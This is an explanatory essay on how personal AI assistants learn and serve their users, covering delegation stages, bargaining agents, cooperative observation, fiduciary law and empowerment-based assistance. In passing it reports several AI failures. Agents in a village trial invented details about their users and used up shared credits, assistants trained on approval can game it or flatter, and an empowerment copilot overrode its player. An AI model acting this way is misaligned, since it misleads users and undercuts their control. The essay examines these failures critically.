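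Well-chosen questions can greatly reduce the amount of data an assistant needs. Suppose an assistant is trying to find the most its user would pay for a book, somewhere between $0 and $64. If it asks "Would you pay $32?" and halves the range after each answer, six questions narrow the price to within a dollar. If it only watches the user accept or refuse the book at random prices, it needs about 126 observations, on average, for the same precision. This assumes that people answer accurately, which is more realistic for the price of a book than for whether they would move abroad to care for a parent. Even so, if Gwern is right, a copy of the user would gain more from an hour of good questions than from many hours of video from the user's glasses.

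### Delegation in stages, and the cost of supervision

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, also want an agent that decides as its user would, but they concentrate on how much to hand over to it. Their "avatar" has a model of the user in two parts, one for fairly stable traits such as values and attitude to risk, and one for what the user knows and has experienced. They describe four stages:

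- **L0:** the agent automates pieces of a task, while the user does the rest and makes the decisions.
- **L1:** the agent carries out longer tasks, but the user still steers the main decisions and checks the results.
- **L2:** the avatar makes routine decisions, and the user steps in at a few set points.
- **L3:** the avatar runs a whole area of the user's affairs, and the user reviews its work afterwards.

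One avatar can be at L3 for groceries and L1 for investments, and the user can withdraw permission at any stage. Wu and colleagues see current products, including Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, as moving from L1 toward L2. If a work trip clashes with a parent–teacher meeting the user promised weeks ago to attend, they say the avatar should look for a later departure and consult the user only if neither commitment can move.

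The proposed Agentic Oversight Index, *U* − *λP*, is meant to measure progress. *U* is the value delivered minus the agent's running costs, divided by a reference scale and passed through the tanh function to keep it between −1 and 1. *P* is the user's burden of supervising the agent as a fraction of the burden of doing the task without one. The supervision burden can include the number of interruptions, the time spent, the difficulty of the decisions and the work of auditing. The weight *λ* sets how much *P* counts.

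Suppose two assistants plan a family trip that would take the user 60 minutes to plan alone, and only time counts as burden. Assistant A finds an excellent trip but needs 30 minutes of the user's attention, so *P* is 0.5. Its net value is 1.10 times the reference scale, so *U* is tanh(1.10), or 0.80. Assistant B finds a decent trip and needs 6 minutes, so *P* is 0.1. Its net value is 0.69 times the scale, so *U* is 0.60.

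| Weight *λ* | Assistant A: 0.80 − 0.5*λ* | Assistant B: 0.60 − 0.1*λ* | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.675 | 0.575 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | tie |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | B |

The assistants' ranking reverses at a weight *λ* of 0.5. Wu and colleagues require only that *λ* be positive, so whoever sets it can decide which assistant ranks first. A provider that wanted to advertise its agent's independence would choose a high value.

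*P* also falls both when an assistant needs less checking and when the user has simply stopped checking it, so the index can't distinguish the two cases. Missed mistakes should lower the delivered value, but that value depends partly on how useful the user finds the result, and a user who doesn't notice a mistake won't mark it down. Some of the "burden" may also be work the user wanted to keep. A parent who enjoys choosing the trip loses that enjoyment with Assistant B, and the index reflects the loss only if the evaluator counts enjoyment as part of the value.

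### Agents that bargain for their users

A good model of the user matters more when the assistant has to deal with other people while its user is away. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind and was writing in a personal capacity, makes such dealings the center of his proposal in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that neighbors could settle many disputes by private deals if it took little time and money to find each other, negotiate and enforce the result. Krier expects AI agents to make these steps quick and inexpensive.

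In Krier's example, a user's child has asthma, so the user's agent announces a price for driving a diesel truck down the street. The delivery company's agent compares that price with the cost of another route. If a neighbor in labor needs to reach the hospital, the agents drop the price. To do this, an agent needs detailed information about its user, such as whether they tolerate loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays. It would learn this from conversations, adjustable settings and experience. Krier calls the agent a "fiduciary extension of yourself". A fiduciary is a little different from a copy because it has a duty to serve the client's interests even where the client would have handled the matter badly.

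Krier's agent follows the user's wishes only within the limits set by the law and, more narrowly, by the provider's terms. He also accepts that easy bargaining doesn't determine who starts with which rights. The family pays if the company has a right to drive its truck on the street, and the company pays if the family has a right to clean air. Krier leaves that choice to existing law and democratic politics, and suggests public funding for basic agents so that poorer people aren't left without one.

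In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had AI agents bargain on behalf of 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each employee for less than 10 minutes, and the agents then bought and sold the employees' belongings without consulting them again. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent predicted its user's taste very well but bought him a snowboard he didn't need, because it was identical to one he already owned.

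The company also ran parallel markets in which it randomly gave people either its strongest model at the time or its smallest. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a 7-point scale where 4 was neutral. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to the results. In this market, the agent's ability mattered more than whether it copied its user's style, and users with a weak agent mostly couldn't tell that they were at a disadvantage. The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues, so strangers with more to gain might bargain differently.

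Krier's essay also helped inspire a larger trial, according to Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world*. In June 2026 the organizers gave personal agents to people at a month-long gathering in California. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* reports 239 agents and 11,593 negotiation sessions, mostly about whom their users should meet. People took up 147 of the 572 introductions that reached them. Residents also created 82 AI personas to divide $10,000 among community projects as their owners would want. The owners did not confirm the final allocation before it was recorded, so the only evidence of how well the votes matched their wishes is a few remarks, such as one owner's comment that theirs "did vote pretty much how I would have". Some agents invented details about their users or credited them with ideas they never had. Agents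 working for individual users also used up the shared credits.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied that last problem under controlled conditions. It compared a single coordinator that served every user with teams of agents that each served one user. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, teams running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 percent of the best possible value, and the coordinator achieved 64 percent. On shared food orders and bookings, the coordinator honored one user's specific request about twice as often as the teams did.

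In a simulated clinic, teams of patients' agents both booked the urgent patient in time and rebooked the displaced one in 70.5 percent of cases. Stricter booking instructions raised this to 95.3 percent, above the coordinator's 84.3 percent. These results count against the hope that loyal agents will coordinate well by themselves. They are less of a problem for Krier, who wants institutions on top of the agents and would have the agents pay each other for concessions. The agents in the budget and clinic tests couldn't make such payments.

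### Where a faithful copy goes wrong

A copy reproduces its user's faults. DAgger's guarantee compares the learner with the demonstrator, so if the user puts off difficult emails for a week, a perfect imitator does too. Gwern wants the copy to produce what the user would have produced "but with higher quality", and attributes part of the improvement to effort. A model can check every reference and try 20 versions of a paragraph when its user would have stopped at two. That extra effort can help with faults that come from tiredness or lack of time, but not with bad judgment, because a copy with bad judgment will also pick the wrong version out of 20. Gwern leaves judgment to the user, who is supposed to develop into someone worth copying.

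A copy also doesn't automatically take its user's side. Gwern calls the model an ally "by definition" because it shares the user's values, but many of those values concern what the user wants for themselves. A complete copy of an ambitious person might want the promotion for itself, like the robot that gets coffee for itself. The designers would have to make sure that such wishes still referred to the user, which imitation alone doesn't do.

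People also change. A copy can adapt by giving recent dinners more weight, as an assistance game can, but it may then treat a temporary change as a lasting one. Suppose it predicts dinners from a running average in which each new day counts for 5 percent. A month after the user becomes a vegetarian, the new diet makes up 79 percent of the average, but a month of takeaways during an illness would make up just as much. If each day counted for 1 percent, either month would make up only 26 percent. No single weight suits both cases, but asking the user would show whether the change was meant to last.

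Wu and colleagues add a limit on the distance between the user's identity and the avatar's model of it. Nobody can measure that distance directly, and the limit would also be met if the user gradually came to resemble the avatar. Krier says the agent should follow the user's own evolution. Gwern says the copy's drift only needs to stay slow enough not to matter within one lifetime.

Drift could be harder to control than that suggests if the copy learns from its own work. At three essays a day, it would write about 90 for each one Gwern now writes, and Gwern plans to test training on answers that the user has accepted or edited. Soon most of the recent evidence about the user would be text that the user had approved but not written. Gwern anticipates part of this problem, which is that models tend to fall into odd, repetitive patterns when they talk to themselves, and proposes replaying the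 conversation up to that point and having the user write the replies instead.

People also do things they don't endorse. If someone reads the news in bed until one in the morning and regrets it every time, a model that imitates them would still open the news at eleven. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that behavior can be inconsistent, but their formal objective still rewards the avatar for giving a high probability to what the user did. Krier raises the same question about bargaining. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and he leaves open whether an agent should correct this tendency or represent it faithfully.

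Gwern would ask the user, and would judge the copy partly by how often the user endorses its work. This improves on copying behavior and brings the proposal close to an assistance game, the framework Gwern cites. But the user may say at noon that they want to be asleep by eleven, and at eleven that they want ten more minutes. A copy trained on both answers can predict which one the user will give at each hour, but it has no way to tell which one to act on.

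## The view that the user should control what is observed and how success is judged

On the third view, the user decides what the assistant may observe and later judges whether it succeeded. Talebirad and colleagues, who described the four grades of observation channel, call this arrangement cooperative observation. The user who wants to be asleep by eleven, but at eleven wants ten more minutes, will probably know the next morning which wish the assistant should have followed.

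In the bookshop, the assistant would see the book only if the user had turned the camera on for shopping. It might save the title, or buy the book if the user had allowed purchases. Some weeks later, the user would decide whether this had helped, and might then let the assistant see more in shops or stop it from seeing anything there.

### One person in three roles

An assistant with incomplete information needs a model of the situation, a signal of which actions are good, and a way to learn more. Most personalized services model the user, but the provider decides what counts as success (minutes watched on a video platform, for example) and what data to collect. In cooperative observation, the person being modeled also judges the assistant's actions and turns its observation on or off.

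Talebirad and colleagues define the parts of one step as follows:

- The **state**, *S*, is the user's situation, including goals, deadlines and commitments as well as inner conditions such as motivation and overload.
- The **channel configuration** records which sources the user has turned on and how much they engage with each.
- The **history**, *H*, contains every observation so far and the configuration under which it arrived. Requests count as observations. Memory files and summaries add nothing new about the user, because the assistant derives them from *H*.
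- The **action**, *A*, is what the assistant's policy chooses, given *H*.
- **Immediate approval**, *R*, sums up the user's ratings, acceptances and corrections at the time.
- **Reflective benefit**, *U*, is the user's considered judgment, at a chosen later date, of whether the action helped.

Suppose that every Thursday for three months, the assistant moves a gym session to make room for a late report. The user taps "accept" each time, so *R* stays high. Later, the user realizes that they have stopped exercising and wishes the assistant had left the sessions alone, so *U* is low. The assistant gets *R* within seconds but may never get *U*. If it learns only from *R*, it can become better at winning approval without becoming more helpful, an example of Goodhart's law. A later section covers evidence that *R* and *U* diverge in practice.

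### The observation ceiling

The model also puts a number on the limit that the channel sets to personal help:

*I*(*S*; *A*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *H*)

*I* is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. One bit halves a set of equally likely possibilities. The left side measures how much the assistant's action depends on the user's state, and the right side measures how much the history reveals about that state. The left side can't be larger because anyone with the same history and policy as the assistant could work out its action, so the action can't reveal anything about the user that the history doesn't.

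Suppose a report is a day late, and the user wants one of four equally likely things from the assistant: to clear some meetings, ask for a later deadline, suggest an outline, or get missing figures from a colleague. Identifying the right one takes 2 bits of information. The assistant's only source is the calendar, which shows just whether the week was full. If it was, the user wants one of the first two, and if it wasn't, one of the last two. The calendar therefore supplies 1 bit, and the best possible assistant picks the right job half the time. A better model would help an assistant that was misreading the calendar, but no model could tailor its help by more than 1 bit until the user gave it access to another source.

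If the user opens their email, the assistant can check whether the colleague has sent the figures. This settles the question in open weeks but not in full ones, so the average rises to 1.5 bits.

| What the assistant can consult | Information about the need | Best possible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 25% |
| Calendar | 1 bit | 50% |
| Calendar and email | 1.5 bits | 75% |
| The user's own accurate answer | 2 bits | 100% |

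The bound does not guarantee any benefit, because it measures only how closely actions follow needs, not whether they meet them. An assistant that recognized all four needs but did a different wrong job for each would reach the full 2 bits. So would an advertiser that showed a different advertisement for each need. A reminder to back up files, sent to everyone on the same day, carries 0 bits but may be quite useful.

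An assistant can also fall well short of the ceiling set by what it observes. It can't consider a year of video for every decision, so it has to select and compress what it has recorded, and a summary made for planning the week may leave out what it needs to explain a bad night's sleep. To find out whether limited observation is holding an assistant back, Talebirad and colleagues propose a test, not yet run, that gives the same model the same real tasks under five conditions: no personal context, a fixed profile, recent logs, calendar and activity traces, and all of these together. Irrelevant text of similar length would serve as a control.

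### When widening the channel is cooperative

Talebirad and colleagues call a change to the channel cooperative if it stays under the user's control and improves reflective benefit. They call an expansion extractive if access or engagement grows without that improvement. Using an assistant every day, or telling it more every month, doesn't show that the relationship is cooperative, since people also do both with services they regret using.

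Under these definitions, a user who freely shares their heart rate for a month and finds that it made no difference has taken part in an extractive expansion, even though nobody misled them. Because the label depends on *U*, the user can apply it only afterwards. Neither definition covers the case where a provider turns on a source without asking and the user is later glad of it. Someone who cares mainly about control would object to that, while someone who cares mainly about benefit might not.

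The operator's objective matters because the same observations can serve opposite ends. Talebirad and colleagues give the example of a student who has drifted from their stated goals for weeks. An assistant that works for the student can point this out, while a platform paid by advertisers can use the same pattern to sell the student distractions. Each new source of observations raises the limit on what either system can achieve.

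Under user control, the assistant has to prove useful before the user gives it more access. Someone connects a calendar, gets a useful plan, and then perhaps connects a second source. Getting started is difficult because the assistant needs personal context to be useful, and the user wants to see that it is useful before sharing any. Talebirad and colleagues cite a trial of a chatbot for New Year's resolutions in which people who told it more about their circumstances got more specific suggestions, but bad suggestions put some people off using it.

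### Six months with Organizm

Organizm, their day-planning prototype, keeps its memory in ordinary files that the user can read, edit and delete. Each day the user records what actually happened. The designer who used it from January to June 2026 wrote this many logs:

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily logs | 24 | 9 | 12 | 21 | 31 | 30 |
| Days in the month | 31 | 28 | 31 | 30 | 31 | 30 |

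Over the same months, the user gave the assistant calendar events, then a shared list of deadlines, weekly and monthly reviews, and financial records. The user also corrected a cost estimate that had left out a recurring expense, and the assistant carried the correction over into later plans.

Useful plans may have made the user willing to report more, but the same pattern could appear if someone started a log in January, lapsed, and resumed because a paper about the log was due. The weekly reviews began while reporting was recovering, so they may have caused the recovery, or the user may have added them because logging had already increased. The data cover one person, with no comparison period, and were compiled afterwards, so they can't separate these explanations, as Talebirad and colleagues acknowledge. The table also counts reports, which don't measure how much the assistant helped the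 user.

### Coco, which learns on the user's own computer

A larger trial tested whether an assistant can learn from continuous observation without sending everything it observes to a provider. In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) built Coco, a desktop assistant that offers help without being asked. Its Observer component follows the screen, mouse and keyboard. Every few seconds, it writes a short note on what the user is doing, guesses their immediate goal, and decides whether to offer help. If it decides to help, a second agent does the work.

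The Observer treats accepted suggestions as positive feedback and rejected ones as negative. If it learned only from these reactions, it could avoid rejection by staying silent, so it also looks back for moments when the user repeated the same operation, got stuck or asked an AI for help. It then revises its own instructions during idle periods.

Ten people used Coco for a week in their normal work, with the Observer running on a single consumer graphics card. The researchers collected only counts of welcome suggestions, rejected suggestions, and requests the user made while Coco was silent. They treated the last two as failures and combined all three counts in an F1 score, which is twice the number of welcome suggestions divided by that doubled number plus the number of failures. For one user, a score of 0.2 means eight failures for every welcome suggestion, and 0.5 means two. The average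 rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Six of the ten scored zero on the first day, and all six later received suggestions they rated as helpful.

Coco evidently became better at something, but no control group used a version that didn't learn. The score can also rise because users give up. With two welcome suggestions, four rejected ones and four unanticipated requests, the score is 0.33, and it rises to 0.5 if the user stops making requests. Shao and colleagues note that the count misses people who wanted help and never asked.

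In a separate test, a language model simulated four kinds of user. Learning raised the score of the model used in the trial from 0.19 to 0.48, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 4.7 to 24.9 percent. Most of the gain came from the two simulated users who were keen on help. For the user who wanted to learn and preferred help only when stuck, the score stayed at 0.39. That is a poor result for this view, because the assistant was supposed to learn when that user wanted help.

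Coco lets the user control where the raw recordings are kept, which is a real gain. It gives the user less control over how success is judged, because it learns from clicks and dismissals, which measure immediate approval. Shao and colleagues warn that it may reinforce undesirable habits, and recommend letting users inspect, correct and reset what it has learned. The second agent receives the Observer's notes and can search its memory, so if that agent runs on a provider's servers, a good deal of information about the user may still leave the computer.

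### Eye2Eye, which users can correct

A user can correct an assistant only if they can tell what it has understood. *Seeing Eye to Eye* (Teng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Eye2Eye, a system built for this purpose on Apple's Vision Pro headset. When the wearer looks at an object for six seconds or handles it, the system interprets what they are doing and can highlight in their view the object it is attending to. For each object it keeps a "card" with its guess at the wearer's intention, its past advice and whether that advice worked. If the wearer says "Not this one, the one next to it", the system revises the card.

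Sixty people aged 21 to 28 took part. Each used either Eye2Eye or a version with the same headset and AI models but without these features. They made coffee with an espresso machine, sorted ten books by rules of their own, and looked for faulty parts on a circuit board.

| Average over the three tasks | Eye2Eye | Comparison system |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with an error | 4.5% | 10.6% |
| Clarifications per task | 0.57 | 1.11 |
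| Completion time | 330 s | 345 s |

The differences in errors and clarifications were significant, and participants trusted Eye2Eye's performance more. The abstract also reports a significant time saving, but the detailed results don't show one. In the book task, Eye2Eye users took longer on average (354 seconds against 309). The system took four or five seconds to respond, and one participant complained that they sometimes decided before the highlight appeared. Another pointed out that holding something doesn't mean wanting to use it.

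The study supports making an assistant's understanding visible and open to revision, though it tested this together with eye tracking and a different style of feedback. In a follow-up, 12 people rated outputs from recorded sessions. Accuracy fell by about 1.4 points on a 7-point scale without the gaze and gesture component, and by about 1.25 without the memory and feedback components. Both reduced versions were no better than the bare model, so the memory helped only in combination with the rest. The corrections also concerned books and coffee beans, which the wearer could check on the spot, whereas it's much harder to notice that an assistant is wrong about why one is avoiding a phone call.

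Participants were comfortable sharing what they saw when looking at a coffee machine, but strongly resisted sharing what they saw while playing with family members. A single decision to turn the camera on, made when setting up the glasses, would not have reflected this difference.

### The burden of being in charge

Exercising this control takes work. Organizm's user lapsed in February despite having every reason to keep reporting. When several sources are open and a plan goes wrong, the user may not know which source to correct. Some people in the chatbot trial were also reluctant to criticize the chatbot. Coco avoids most of this work by reading reactions, but it then learns *R* rather than *U*.

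As a compromise, the user could judge a random sample of past actions. If an assistant takes 50 actions a day, reviewing two a week gives about 100 judgments a year, out of about 18,000 actions. That is enough to estimate what share of the actions helped, to within about 10 percentage points. Sampling is a bad way to find rare disasters, because a mistake that occurs once in 1,000 actions has about a 90 percent chance of not appearing in the sample.

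A more basic problem is that users decide what to share before knowing what it will reveal. Someone who shares sleep data to plan their mornings may not expect the assistant to infer an illness. Combining sources makes this worse. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) warn that an agent with access to many parts of someone's life could infer cognitive decline, financial distress or immigration status from data it gathered for unrelated errands. The user also can't consent on behalf of bystanders recorded by a camera.

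Talebirad and colleagues want users to give permission for particular purposes and kinds of inference, and the assistant to show what it has inferred. Withdrawing permission should also apply to summaries, backups, passwords and queued actions. These measures would limit the damage from a choice the user regrets, but they can't make an insurer forget what it has already learned. Removing someone's data from a model trained on it, like the copy Gwern proposes, is also harder than deleting a file.

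The formal model gives the user control of the channel and the ratings, but not of the policy, which the provider normally supplies. An update could make the assistant favor a partner's hotels without changing any of the user's permissions. The provider can also end the service. Humane's AI Pin, a wearable assistant, lost its servers within days of HP's acquisition in February 2025. Portable files and local storage don't reveal what an update changed, but they let users leave with their history, which they must then secure themselves.

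### A legal duty of loyalty

Several legal scholars would therefore put obligations on the provider. Krier borrowed the word "fiduciary" for an agent that serves its user's interests, a standard the law already applies to doctors and lawyers. Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed extending it to digital platforms more than a decade ago, but the idea never became established in law, as Marks recounts in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*. The comparison with doctors and lawyers fits an assistant better than a platform because an assistant acts in the user's name. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, wants designers to build conversational agents as fiduciaries. Kolt (2026) uses the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, to identify problems with AI agents' loyalty, their discretion, and the gap between what they know and what their users know.

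Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that the duty must fall on the companies that develop and deploy an agent, because the software has no assets and can't be sued. They ask Congress to legislate because existing law probably wouldn't create the duty, since an agency relationship requires the user to have direct control over the agent's actions. Companies would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent, avoid steering users toward their own products against the users' interests, and get informed consent before using the data for anything beyond the user's instructions. The agent would also need the user's approval before taking certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial ones.

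Supporters of this view don't think disclosure is enough, because a user who is never shown a cheaper hotel can't judge how much the company's commission affected the assistant's recommendation. They don't think lawsuits would be enough either, since each user loses little and most never find out. They would also have incidents reported to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

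A bill now before the US Senate addresses part of this view. The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a June 2026 discussion draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, would let people appoint an agent to act for them on online platforms with more than 50 million US customers. The agent could not benefit itself to the user's detriment or use the user's data for advertising, and it would have to keep real-time records that the user could ask to see. In a summary, the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) calls this "a duty of loyalty to their user". The draft places the duties on the agent but makes the provider answerable for a pattern of violations. Warner introduced the bill on July 21, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026).

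Such agents are a long way from being able to operate as planned. Tech Policy Press noted in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* that the draft's technical prerequisites were not yet in place. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the introduced bill doesn't settle who pays when an agent told to "book a good hotel in New York" spends far more than the user expected. The draft's definition of an agent also seems to exclude an assistant that only watches through glasses and gives advice, without acting on a large platform.

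Unlike cooperative observation, the draft doesn't let users waive the duties, even by consenting. A user couldn't, for example, sell their shopping history through the agent in exchange for a lower fee. Genasci Smith and colleagues would allow such uses with informed consent, which leaves the user more control. But if people can't foresee what their data will reveal, a ban protects them better than another consent form, and it removes the provider's reason to keep asking for consent.

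Neither proposal fully resolves the difference between what users approve of and what benefits them. Under the draft, an agent may not act against the user's directions or cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm. If a user who is behind on the rent tells the agent to buy a $400 jacket, buying it may cause such harm, but buying a cheaper one instead would go against the user's directions.

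## The view that initiative and choice should stay with the user

Supporters of this fourth view don't want an assistant to act on goals it has inferred, even if its inferences are usually right. An assistant that only gave advice would not have to decide whether to buy the $400 jacket. It could point out that the rent is overdue, show the user a cheaper jacket, and leave the buying to them.

One reason is that a mistaken action is harder to recover from than mistaken advice. A useless suggestion wastes a few seconds, but when the assistant acts on a wrong guess, the user has to notice, find out what happened and put it right, which isn't always possible. Another reason is that there may be no goal to infer yet, since people often work out what they want by choosing. Someone who compares four books in a shop may leave with an interest that nothing in their past predicted. If the assistant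 has already ordered the book they seemed most likely to want, that interest may never develop, and the purchase will look like a correct prediction.

Designers can act on this view by restricting the assistant to giving advice and carrying out explicit requests, or by letting it act unprompted to increase what the user is able to do, whatever the user turns out to want.

### Angels in the pocket and on the shoulder

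*Design Sketches* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, outlines five tools to help people make decisions they would still endorse later. Some are "angels-in-the-pocket", which do nothing until the user calls on them. With "deep briefing", for example, the user describes a decision, and the system reads their email and other data they have shared, compares the options from several perspectives and writes a short brief. The user can then expand any part or rerun the analysis with different assumptions.

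Forethought's "guardian angel" constantly monitors the user's email, chats, documents and phone, and steps in when the user seems about to do something they will regret. It might show a faint visual cue, ask a gentle question or give an explicit warning, depending on the risk. A simple first version would flag an angry email and suggest waiting before sending it.

The briefing tool leaves initiative and choice to the user. The guardian angel acts unprompted but still lets the user choose. It also has to infer the user's goals, because identifying a regrettable email depends on what this user regrets. Forethought warns that similar tools, "fallen angels", could constrain or manipulate people, and that users will find a guardian angel annoying unless it is very reliable. Both tools are sketches with no test results.

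### Cyborgism

*Cyborgism* (2023), by Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher janus, goes further in having a person direct the work. They wrote it for AI safety researchers. Language models trained only to predict text, not to act as chatbots, wandered off the subject, lost track of long plans and gave very different answers from one attempt to the next. Kees and janus proposed to leave these faults, which most developers wanted to fix, and have a person supply the missing purpose. *The Compleat Cybornaut*, an introduction to the idea, describes this as keeping agency, planning and goal formation under human control.

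The main example used by people who hold this view is Loom, a program that displays a model's text as a branching tree. The user generates several continuations from any point, cuts off the bad ones, and continues from the best. Someone who picks one of four continuations at each of 20 points selects one text out of about a trillion. This gives the user a lot of control, although the model writes every sentence unless the user adds some.

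Kees and janus also make an argument that poses a problem for request-only assistants. They distinguish an agent, which pursues a built-in goal, from a "genie", which carries out an order and waits for the next one. The waiting is the main difference, since a genie needs nearly all the skills of an agent. OpenClaw, the agent program behind VisionClaw, is a genie, so a provider could make it act unprompted with a fairly small change. In 2023, part of the safety of cyborgism came from the models' lack of such skills. Developers have since supplied many of them, so the user's control now depends much more on how the product works than on what the model cannot do.

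### When an assistant would count as part of its user

If the assistant were literally part of the user's mind, asking which of them took the initiative would make little sense. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a tool can become part of a mind by doing what memory or thought would otherwise do. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, much as someone else would remember it. Clark and Chalmers point out that Otto relies on the notebook constantly, he can easily get at its contents, he believes what he finds there without checking, and the information is there because he consciously accepted it at some earlier time. They were less sure that the last feature is necessary.

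An assistant would therefore have to be something the user rarely acted without, but even VisionClaw's designers used it for less than half an hour a day. It would have to be available whenever the user needed it, but a wearable is no longer available once its provider has switched off the servers. The user would have to accept its answers as readily as their own memories, which would have been unwise when VisionClaw misread receipts. If the fourth condition also applies, it excludes most of the assistant's memory, because the software writes its own summaries of what the camera recorded and the user never reads most of them.

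Meeting these conditions would also weaken oversight, because the user would come closest to having an extended mind by believing everything the assistant retrieves. Otto's notebook only stores what he knows, whereas an assistant may also make recommendations. It could perhaps qualify as part of its user's memory and still be an outside adviser whenever it recommended something. Clark and Chalmers add that interfering with a person's surroundings may in some cases be as serious as interfering with the person. If so, a provider that altered an assistant's stored notes would be doing something much worse than changing a product.

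### How much choice advice leaves

Advice also steers people. Suppose a user is looking for an apartment, 40 are available, and the assistant presents five. Picking one out of 40 takes log₂ 40, or about 5.3, bits of information. The assistant contributes 3 of those bits, more than half, by cutting the list to an eighth, and the user contributes the other 2.3 by making the final choice.

Training can bias the shortlist even if nobody intends it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) notes that training on human feedback can encourage flattery over accuracy, and that most data on people's preferences captures what they like in the short term. An adviser with this training might favor apartments that look good in photographs over ones that are pleasant to live in. A guardian angel has more influence because it chooses when to give advice, and it is designed to notice when the user is tired or upset.

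Supporters of advice-only designs can reply that every adviser, including a friend or a search engine, filters the options, and that the user can examine a shortlist before anything happens. The user can ask for the other 35 apartments, or for the case against the first one. This works well for an apartment but less well for a year of small recommendations, because hardly anyone will ask each time what the assistant left out.

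Explicit requests have a different weakness, which is that people leave a lot out of them. An assistant that inferred nothing would have to ask about price, stairs and much else before booking a hotel. A more workable rule would let the assistant infer how the user wants a request carried out, but not infer new tasks.

That rule still fails when users don't notice that they need help. If the glasses record a passport on the kitchen table as the user leaves for the airport, an assistant that only responds to requests stays silent, although shared senses would be most useful at such moments. The user could make a standing request, such as "tell me if I'm about to leave something I'll need", so that the assistant would interrupt on the user's instructions. But the user has to think of that request in advance, just as they have to remember to make an exception for calls from the hospital.

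### An objective that doesn't mention goals

The other design gives the assistant something to aim for that doesn't depend on a guess about what the user wants. Empowerment is the largest mutual information between a person's actions and the later state of the world:

*E*(*s*) = max<sub>*p*(*a*)</sub> *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

Here *s* is the current state, *A* is the person's next few actions, *S*′ is the state that follows, and *p*(*a*) is a rule that gives each course of action a probability. The formula takes the maximum over all such rules, so it measures what the person could bring about rather than what they are likely to do. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) explain in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that if chance plays no part, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes.

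If a user in a corridor can reach 8 rooms, their empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If the assistant unlocks a door and makes 16 rooms reachable, their empowerment rises to 4 bits, and the assistant doesn't need to know which room the user wants. A second door to a room they could already reach adds nothing. Reliability also matters. An elevator with two buttons gives 1 bit if it always goes to the right floor, but only 0.53 bits if it goes to the wrong one 10 percent of the time.

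Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, turned this measure into a method of assistance and tested it with real users. They began with a simulation in which heavy blocks trapped a person on a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see where the person wanted to go. It either tried to infer the destination or moved blocks to increase the person's empowerment. These are the success rates over 100 trials, with the average number of steps in successful trials:

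| Assistant | Person in a corner | Person in the center |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Increases empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |

When goal inference failed, the assistant had usually put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then stood next to it and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence about the goal. Empowerment avoided this but made the route longer, so it is best when the assistant's list of candidate goals is long or wrong. Goal inference was better when the list was short and correct.

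In the user study, 20 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot shared the controls but couldn't see the flags. Exact empowerment takes too long to calculate during a game, so Du and colleagues gave the copilot a bonus based on a rough substitute, the spread of final positions over ten random continuations. Players landed successfully 33 percent of the time with this copilot and 17 percent with one trained without the bonus. They also found parts of the task easier, though the difference in how much control they felt was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The weight on the bonus had to be small. When it was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a lander in the air can reach more positions than one that has landed.

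### From kitchens to code

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) made the calculation practical for more complicated settings in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. They used "effective empowerment", which measures how much a person's actions influence later states when the person behaves as they actually do, instead of as they could at best. Their assistant learns to predict the future both with and without the person's current action as an input. The more the action improves the prediction, the higher the assistant's reward.

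They tested it in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated cook that had learned from recordings of human players. The average scores were:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Earlier method (AvE) | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

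The new method won in all three kitchens. But in the cramped room, an assistant that moved at random did much better than the one that inferred rewards, so this is weak evidence against goal inference done well. Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees a certain average reward for the person. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world, but real users are much more likely to want some states than others.

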